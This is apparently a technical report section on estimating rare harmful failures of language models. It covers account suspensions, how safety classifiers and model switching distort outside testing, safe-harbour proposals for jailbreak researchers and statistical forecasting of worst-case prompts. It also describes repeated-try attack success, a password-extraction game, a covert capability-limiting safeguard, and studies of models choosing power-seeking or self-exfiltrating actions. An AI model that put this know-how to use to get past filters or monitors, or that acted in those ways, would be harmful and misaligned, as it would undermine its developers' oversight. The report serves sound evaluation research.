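Anthropic (2026) publishes half-yearly enforcement totals on its Transparency Hub. The table combines the latest figures with those from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
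| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The last column does not measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because there was only one appeal for every 29 bans in the latest half-year, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Some decisions may also concern appeals from an earlier period.

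The totals do not separate researchers from other users, or API accounts from chat app accounts. They also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country. A researcher therefore can't use them to estimate the risk of losing an account or how long an appeal takes.

Documented cases are few. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe one case, in which an artist's tests suggested that Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification. The artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

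These cases date from 2024 or earlier, and the only one with published details didn't involve measuring a rare failure. Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement at the time as often lax. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in a later policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), that companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. It is unclear from the published cases whether companies singled out critics or applied general rules regardless of who held the account.

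### What a suspension does to the result

Suppose each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the account suspended. The test lasts about 10,000 prompts on average. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 prompts can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. Half of these tests end within about 6,900 prompts, and the chance of completing 300,000 prompts is e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion.

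| Chance of suspension per prompt | Average prompts before suspension | Failure rate ruled out by a clean test of that length | Chance of completing 300,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 330 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 74% |

To have a 90% chance of completing the test, the tester needs a suspension risk below about 1 in 2.8 million per prompt.

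Even a tester who needs only one example of the failure has to find it before the provider suspends the account. If each query has probability p of producing the failure and probability q of triggering a suspension, the chance that a failure comes first is about p/(p + q). When p is 1 in 100,000 and q is 1 in 10,000, that chance is 1 in 11.

Treating the risk of suspension as constant is a simplification. A developer might suspend an account after a certain number of flagged requests, and then every test on that subject would end at about the same point. Outsiders know neither the rule nor the risk, so they can't plan for a suspension as they can for a spending cap.

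The risk of suspension also falls mostly on the prompts that matter most. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 asks for dangerous help, and each of these has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account suspended, while the rest have none. The test still lasts 10,000 prompts on average, but only 100 of them are dangerous requests. If all 100 get clean replies, the model could still fail on up to 3% of such requests. Some researchers avoid the risk by not studying dangerous requests. According to informal discussions summarised by Longpre and colleagues, uncertainty about how companies would react gave researchers an incentive to study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones.

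A suspension can even hide the failure that caused it. If a model fails once in 10,000 samples, and a monitoring system withholds each harmful reply and suspends the account, the tester sees only clean replies and then an error. If the developer reinstates the account after every appeal and the tester continues to 300,000 samples, the model will have failed about 30 times and the tester will have recorded none of those failures. The usual calculation would then give an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate.

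It is safest to count a sample that ended in a suspension as a possible failure. With one suspension and no other failures, the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 4.74/n. Sending the prompts in random order also helps, because the prompts completed before a suspension are then close to a fair sample of all the planned prompts.

### When a filter or another model answers

A developer may block single requests far more often than it suspends accounts. Anthropic runs automated checks called classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists what they are meant to catch: offensive cybersecurity techniques, many biology questions with both harmless and harmful uses, attempts at distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models. Anthropic describes these filters as intentionally broad.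 They affect subjects including virology and toxicology, so an outsider who sent Fable the questions about dangerous substances that Jones and colleagues used would probably be testing the filter rather than the model most of the time.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request normally goes to a Claude Opus model instead. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model replied. On the API, a blocked request comes back as a refusal unless the customer has set up switching. Anthropic uses the same kind of switching for Opus 5 and 5.5.

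Testers can easily misread these refusals in a large test. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that the API reports success and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, whether a filter blocked the request or the model declined. A separate field can name the filter, but it may be empty. If the tester has asked for automatic switching to Opus, some Opus replies carry no marker in the text, particularly later in a conversation that has already switched. The usage record shows which model answered. Software that relies on the name of the requested model will attribute Opus's replies, including its failures, to Fable.

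When Bricken and colleagues wrote their guide in June 2026, automatic switching on Anthropic's servers did not work for batch requests. A tester using the half-price batch service would therefore get a refusal where someone using the app got an answer from Opus.

Suppose the filter blocks 95% of dangerous biology requests, Fable answers 1 in 100 of the rest harmfully, and Opus answers 1 in 1,000 of the blocked ones harmfully. On the API, without switching to Opus, the failure rate per dangerous request is 5% × 1%, or 1 in 2,000. In the app, Opus adds 95% × 0.1%, which raises the rate to about 1 in 690. About two thirds of those failures come from Opus. Neither figure gives Fable's own failure rate on these requests, because nobody outside the company has seen how it would have answered the other 95%.

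Blocked requests limit what a test with no observed failures can show. Suppose a filter blocks 300 of 300,000 requests and the other replies contain no failures. The deployed system passes because the blocked requests gave the user nothing harmful, so the ceiling on its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. For the underlying model, all 300 blocked requests might have led to failures, which raises the ceiling to about 1 in 900. More samples won't lower that ceiling much, because the filter will keep blocking about 1 request in 1,000. The tester can still state the lower ceiling for Fable if the report limits the prompt distribution to requests that the filter lets through.

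The deployed system is the right one to test for claims about what users can get from a service today and for developers' claims about their filters. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after a reported bypass, it added a classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes 299 attempts, all of them blocked, and the usage policy would require prior authorisation for each one.

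Evaluators need to test the underlying model when they want to know how it behaves on its own, or what would happen if someone got past the filters. Developers can run a model without filters, as Anthropic did in 133 million contractor exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Some outside evaluators get models with the filters removed, but ordinary customers do not. For failures that no filter targets, such as calculator hacking, testing with or without filters should give much the same result.

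Developers revise filters without changing the model's name. Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable 5 and 5.1 on 6 August 2026 and expected healthcare professionals to get more help from Fable 5 afterwards. A biology test that ran through that date measured two different systems. Anthropic has also started charging for some requests blocked before any output, which were free in June. It charges for those blocked by the biology, distillation and model-development filters, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5.1's list price, a blocked 500-token prompt costs half a cent.

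The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a grader runs on Fable, the replies it grades can therefore trigger the checks.

All this assumes that the tester can see when a filter has acted. For a short time in June 2026, testers sometimes could not, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 with a safeguard that covertly limited its effectiveness on requests related to developing advanced language models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic reversed the policy within days and, in a statement to Fortune (2026), promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 and, on the API, a reason for each refusal.

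*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called hiding the safeguard the wrong tradeoff. A hidden safeguard is worse for a tester than a block, because a weakened reply looks like any other sample.

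### The safe harbour proposal

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. In the United States, it could otherwise try to sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law on circumventing technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any it suspends by mistake.

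In return, researchers would report vulnerabilities promptly, avoid harming users or accessing their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period after reporting, usually 90 days. They would not release the details at all where that would break the law. The legal promise would cover only civil claims. In some places, knowingly generating certain material is a crime whatever the purpose, and no company can waive that.

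For someone measuring a rare failure, the legal promise alone would not be enough, because a suspended account still ends the test. Reinstatement would help only partly, because with a suspension risk of 1 in 10,000 per prompt, a test of 300,000 samples would face about 30 suspensions. If each appeal took a week, the appeals would add more than half a year. Approval in advance would suit such a test much better. The proposal suggests that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. It also acknowledges that a company might accept only a few partners and leave out its critics.

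Developers have serious reasons to enforce their rules. Anthropic argues that models trained on stolen outputs may lack the original's safeguards, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*. The company also loses customers through enforcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that rule-breaking customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

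The hardest objection is that attackers can claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on a later review of how people had behaved, so it would not cover malicious use. That works well for lawsuits, which come later anyway, but less well for filters and suspensions, since a developer can't take back weapons instructions after finding out that the recipient lied. This is another argument for vetting people before they start.

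The proposal came with a survey of seven companies' practices. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, and some had legal safe harbours. But these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access, and Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. The survey found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

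Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. Anthropic now handles appeals and publishes the totals. It also has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offers free API credits for safety research. Its usage policy still requires prior authorisation for jailbreak testing and allows suspension on suspicion.

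In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop reports that it covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour, and builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research. The safe harbour protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

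Bug bounties are another authorised route, but they reward finding failures, so a tester who sends 300,000 prompts and finds none has nothing to submit. Anthropic, for example, has offered up to $25,000 for a single verified universal jailbreak, a method that gets past Claude's safety measures across many topics.

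## Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Costs, rate limits and suspensions can leave a tester with a thousand prompts when counting failures would take hundreds of thousands. Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely it is to produce a failure. They then use the highest of these probabilities to extrapolate to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

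### Ten prompts and a straight line

The method starts by measuring every evaluation prompt's elicitation probability, p.

Each probability then becomes a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Higher scores mean greater risk. The inner logarithm puts the probabilities on a scale of orders of magnitude. The outer one keeps p below 100% however high the score rises.

The tester ranks the prompts by score and gives each a survival probability, the share of prompts that score at least as high. Among 1,000 prompts, that is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores gives a straight line:

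log(survival probability) = a × score + b

To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, the tester extends the line to a survival probability of 1 in 100,000, reads off the score and converts it back to p.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two thresholds, −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3. If the scores follow a straight line, −log₁₀ p shrinks by the same proportion, here a quarter, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

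| Number of prompts | −log p (base 10) | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.53 | 29% |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about 2% of the time. Without the outer logarithm, the forecast from the same two measurements would be 10% at 100,000 prompts and 100% at a million.

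### What extreme value theory assumes

The average of many random draws tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual draws are distributed. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the largest draw. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three types, depending on the tail of the original distribution. One type arises from heavy tails, which keep producing enormous values, and another from tails with a hard upper limit. The Gumbel type lies between these and arises from tails that thin out roughly exponentially. If the tail is exactly exponential, the logarithm of the survival probability (the chance that a draw exceeds a given score) falls linearly as the score rises.

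Jones and colleagues assume that their scores have a Gumbel tail, by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computation used. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try a straight-line fit, but it is weak evidence that the fit will hold.

Even a Gumbel tail may still curve over the range being forecast when values are plotted against the logarithm of their probability. In a normal distribution, which has a Gumbel tail, one draw in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 above it. Extending a straight line through those two points gives 4.62 for one draw in 100,000, but the correct figure is 4.26.

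Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify a second assumption, unrelated to the shape of the tail. The evaluation set must contain the kinds of prompt that will score highest in real use.

### Three measures of risk

Worst-query risk, one of three quantities that Jones and colleagues forecast, is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, as in the table above. It matters most when people can find and share a prompt that elicits the failure.

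Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To find it, the tester reads the line in the other direction, from the threshold to the share of prompts. In the example, about 1 prompt in 6.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time, and about 1 in 100 billion would fail more than half the time.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when n prompts get one reply each:

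aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, can be high even if no single prompt fails often. In the example, the 1% of prompts most likely to fail would produce 0.54 failures on average out of 100,000 prompts. This makes the aggregate risk at least 42%, although the worst prompt fails only 2% of the time. With a million prompts, the aggregate risk exceeds 99%.

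The same calculation gives a failure rate, because the failure rate is the average elicitation probability. The top 1% of prompts contribute about 1 in 180,000 to it. For comparison, sending 1,000 prompts once each without a failure gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, which holds whatever the shape of the tail. The forecast is a best guess that depends on the line, and it has no confidence level.

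### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using the prompts described earlier, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous substances. In most of the experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because a single pass through the model is enough to compute its probability. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

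The line came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so gives the ten highest no special weight.

| Forecast for the dangerous substances | Average error of the line, in orders of magnitude | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
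|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. The other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, even if every forecast in the first group missed by a full factor of ten.

Larger evaluation sets made the forecasts more accurate. For the worst of 10,000 prompts, the average error fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.29 with 1,000. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the error, so much of the error came from which prompts happened to be drawn. A tester with only one evaluation set can't reduce the error this way.

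A second group of experiments tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating actions (copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere) in multiple-choice questions. The prompts were 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each giving the model a role such as health assistant. On single questions, the line's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by 12. But a forecast is most useful when no evaluation prompt has yet raised that probability above 50%, and in those cases the line's advantage was smaller, with an error of 14 points against the baseline's 18.

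None of these forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, and forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody can check without testing at that scale.

### Forecasting without log-probabilities

Nearly all of these experiments used the model's log-probabilities, so 1,000 prompts took about 1,000 passes through the model. Not all APIs return log-probabilities, and an outsider without them has to estimate each elicitation probability by sampling.

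Seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 tries takes about 10,000 replies, so doing this for 1,000 prompts takes about ten million. At Claude Fable 5.2's batch price of 2.2 cents per short reply, that costs $220,000. Even then, a prompt with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of showing no failures. Its estimated failure probability is then zero, which has no finite score, so the prompt can't be plotted. If a test finds no failures, sampling alone can't produce a forecast.

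If new prompts are easy to get, sending ten million different ones once each is often better than forecasting by sampling, which makes more sense when prompts are scarce. In the worked example, sending that many would produce about 54 failures from the top 1% of prompts alone, enough to measure their contribution to the failure rate to within about 27% without extrapolating.

Jones and colleagues suggest saving replies by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten most likely to fail. How much this saves depends on how often the top ten fail. If each fails at least 1% of the time, the tester can drop any prompt that gives 300 replies without a failure, because a top-ten prompt would have at most about a 5% chance of doing so. Screening 1,000 prompts then takes at most 300,000 replies. If 50 prompts remain and each gets another 1,000 replies, the total rises to 350,000,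 or about $7,700. But if the top ten fail only once in 10,000 tries, the same rule requires 30,000 replies without a failure before the tester can drop a prompt, and stopping early saves nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes using more precise estimates of elicitation probability in these forecasts, but the more efficient estimators generally need more access than an ordinary API account provides.

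In one smaller study, Jones and colleagues did rely on sampling, drawing 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced a failure. With 10,000 prompts, that comes to at least a million replies. They counted a reply as a failure if it contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. Forecasts of the worst-query risk for 1,000 to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The highest probability in the evaluation set, used as the forecast, was off by a factor of 3. When the worst prompt's failure probability exceeded 50% only in the larger set, the line predicted this 75% of the time.

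These errors are far smaller than in the main experiments, but the task was easier. The lowest nonzero failure rate measurable with 100 replies is 1%, so these forecasts started from prompts that already failed fairly often. They also covered at most two orders of magnitude. The study therefore provides little evidence about prompts that fail once in 10,000 tries.

### What can bend the line

The ten highest scores depend heavily on chance. The method treats the highest-scoring of 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,000 prompt, but there is a 5% chance that its score is rarer than 1 in 19,500 and a 5% chance that it is more common than 1 in 334. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this also biases the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the highest-scoring prompt is on average rarer than the method assumes, which tends to make the forecast too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated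 more often than they underestimated.

Errors in measuring p add to the uncertainty. In the worked example, doubling the top prompt's estimated probability to 2 in 1,000 raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 2% to 6%, and halving it lowers the forecast to 0.6%. For a billion prompts, the same two changes give forecasts of 56% and 9%. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts. A tester can at least refit the line with five or twenty points and report how much the forecast changes.

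Ten points are also too few to show which type of tail the scores have. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the tail index, which is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavy tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard test of fit, so passing such a test is weak evidence that an estimate is reliable. By the approximation Zhou uses, an index estimated from ten points has a standard error of about 0.3, which makes all three types plausible.

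The larger samples offer some support for the Gumbel assumption. After Zhou converted the toxicity scores to log-odds, the four open-weight models had indices between −0.18 and 0, but for two of them the 95% interval excluded zero, which suggests an upper limit. This evidence about elicitation probabilities is indirect, because the scores measured how toxic single replies were rather than how often a prompt produced a toxic one.

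Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on eleven open-weight models. They used WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic, and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no clear trend by model size. The test was harsh, because they fitted the line to only 44 prompts and the figures describe each model's worst case. Still, underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and these prompts came from real users, whereas Jones and colleagues used prompts written by a model.

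With a larger evaluation set, the forecast can become too high instead of too low. On a similar score for one of these models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores approach an upper limit outside the range seen in the evaluation set, though their checks couldn't confirm it. Because the error can go in either direction, a tester can't correct the forecast by multiplying it by a standard safety factor.

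A rare kind of prompt can make the method fail completely. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret, and made 0.32% of the prompts unusually strong attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the evaluation set contained none, the line described only the weaker attacks. The same can happen at a realistic scale. A set of 1,000 evaluation prompts will almost always miss a kind that makes up 1 prompt in 100,000, and the ten highest scores will usually contain no sign of it, even if every prompt of that kind causes a failure.

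None of this accounts for differences between the evaluation prompts and real use, which Jones and colleagues did not study. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation set from the mildest attacks in their game and the deployment set from the others, the typical error grew from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest taking evaluation prompts from past usage or a small beta test, but only the developer can do that. Attackers may also change their prompts in response to the model.

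In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the scaling Jones and colleagues found may reflect the prompts in the dataset more than the model's output. If they are right, a line fitted to prompts from one generator can't be used to forecast failures on prompts from another, even for the same model.

Angell and colleagues removed one weakness of the original experiments by estimating the probability of any harmful reply, not just of one fixed sentence. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, estimated the probabilities for 30% of the 7,725 prompts, and used them to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the second set was only about 2.3 times the size of the first, and because the split was random, both sets contained rewordings of nearly every request. The result therefore shows that the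 probabilities are useful for prediction, but it is a weak test of extrapolation to new kinds of request. Estimating the probabilities also required access to the models' weights.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned small models to make the line accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. Only someone who can train the model can do this, and an outsider would need to know whether the developer had done it.

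### Forecasts from replies alone

Two newer methods need only the model's replies, though they answer different questions. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many harmful requests from a fixed set an attacker will get answered by trying each one again and again. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, and fit it to the number of successes for each. The share of requests answered after N tries then follows from the share after a smaller number, n:

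share after N = 1 − (1 − share after n) × (n/N)^α

The fit supplies α, which determines how quickly the share of unanswered requests falls as the number of tries grows. If an attacker gets 30% of requests answered within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 72%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Testing 200 requests this way takes 20,000 replies, or about $440 at Fable's batch price. Many outsiders could afford this, if the developer permits the requests. But the forecast extends only to ten times as many tries and covers only the requests and attack tested. If every try fails, there are no successes from which to estimate α.

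*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar fit and directs further tries to the problems that the model solves least often, because the result after many tries depends mostly on them. In a jailbreak test, these would be the requests that the model answers least often. Jones and colleagues' line depends instead on the prompts that fail most often, so further tries would go to those.

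*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids extrapolation by estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages. Its method, RareTrap, generates prompts from random numbers with the help of a separate open-weight model, and scores the severity of the tested model's replies. It sets a severity cutoff that keeps a fixed share of the prompts, say the top tenth, and makes small random changes to the numbers behind them. It accepts a changed prompt only if the reply still meets the cutoff, then raises the cutoff and repeats. If three rounds each keep a tenth and a fifth of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

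Eshra and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. In those two models they measured excessively long output, which suits the method because a program can count tokens and length varies by degrees. A grader that returns only "refused" or "complied" would give the early rounds no intermediate scores to improve on. The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a random process, unlike anything a typical user would write, so Eshra and colleagues present the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a failure will happen in use.

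## Estimators that need fewer samples but more access

If a model fails with probability p, n samples contain about n × p failures, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(n × p). Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p samples. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is a million samples, or $22,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's batch price. For 1 in 100,000, it is ten million samples and $220,000. Some estimators can need far fewer samples, but nearly all of them require the tester to look inside the model, alter it, or at least read the probabilities it assigns to text.

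### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling generates replies from an altered model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes the reply y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if not. The original model's failure rate is the sum of p(y) × h(y) over all possible replies, and multiplying and dividing by q(y) doesn't change it:

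failure rate = Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's replies, in which each failure counts with weight p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. The tester samples n replies from the altered model, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. This estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

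Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 samples, the altered model fails half the time, and every failure has a weight of 0.0002. The average is then 0.5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's failure rate. A test of 500 samples from the altered model contains about 250 failures, and chance variation in that number gives the estimate a relative standard error of 4.5%. Plain sampling would need five million samples to be as precise.

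Real weights vary. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, complying outright in 1 in 20,000 replies and hiding the answer in a story in another 1 in 20,000. The altered model complies outright in half of its replies but writes the story in 1 in 10,000. Outright compliance then has a weight of 0.0001 and a story a weight of 0.5. In 95% of tests with 500 samples, no story appears, and the tester reports half the true rate with an apparent error of 4.5%. If a story does appear, the estimate rises to about ten times the true rate.

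Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

relative variance = (1 − r + D) / (r × n)

Here r is the altered model's failure rate, and D measures how far its mix of failures differs from the original's. With equal weights, D is zero. In the example with the story, D is about 1,250, and getting the error down to 10% takes about 250,000 samples, a quarter as many as plain sampling. The tester can't reliably measure D from the test itself, because the altered model rarely produces the failures that contribute most to it. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't be used to certify that the altered model covers failures nobody has seen.

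Long replies make this harder because the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 130.

Finding no failures is also much less informative here than in plain sampling, because n clean samples put a ceiling of 3/n only on the altered model's failure rate. The original model may fail more often than that in ways that the alteration suppresses.

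### Estimating over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem for language models in a simplified setting. They built prompts from randomly drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and had the model always pick the most probable next token. The task was to estimate how often the model would pick a given target token.

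The experiments used three small models with one, two and four layers. Each model was run on about 4.3 billion prompts from each of eight distributions to measure the true probabilities. Each estimator then had 65,536 model calls to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, for which plain sampling would almost always find nothing.

Two of Wu and Hilton's estimators applied importance sampling to the prompts. The simpler one treated each position separately and raised the probability of every token that tended to increase the target's score. The other took a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high score, so it could also find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The simpler method did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to more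 complex interactions between tokens in larger models.

Two other methods extrapolated from activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. One split each prompt's activations into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts as if they were independent. With this method, 65,536 prompts can give over four billion artificial combinations, some of which produce the target token even if no real prompt in the sample does. It beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. The other, simpler method fitted a bell curve and was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

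Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if the search finds prompts that trigger the output. Their example is a model that returns a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy if one treats the outputs as random. A backdoor with a secret trigger could defeat a search in the same way.

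For the rarest targets, the searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula is undefined at zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that testers don't have those probabilities in practice. It proposes a scoring formula that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

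The study also introduces an estimator that works in stages, like RareTrap, but on activations instead of prompts. At each stage it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token.

When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. That bias makes it suitable for setting a ceiling on a failure rate, but not for accusing a developer of understating the rate.

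The benchmark is least reliable for the rarest outputs. At a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four hits, so the "true" value has a relative standard error of 48%. The staged method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. All of these results concern single tokens from models with at most four layers, so they are weak evidence about harmful replies from a large model.

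### Estimating the risk of one prompt

To find out what a user could get by repeating one request, the tester has to fix the prompt and let the replies vary. Angell and colleagues first did this by plain sampling, in the study described at the start, and then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each request with far fewer samples.

They made the altered model by activation steering, which shifts the activations in a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour while the model writes. A stronger shift causes more failures but makes the weights less even. To limit this, they could blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first part of the reply. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. This suits refusals, which often depend on the first few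 words. They ran an automated search for the best combination of settings on 10% of the requests, then used that combination for all the requests.

Estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and about 500 samples to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

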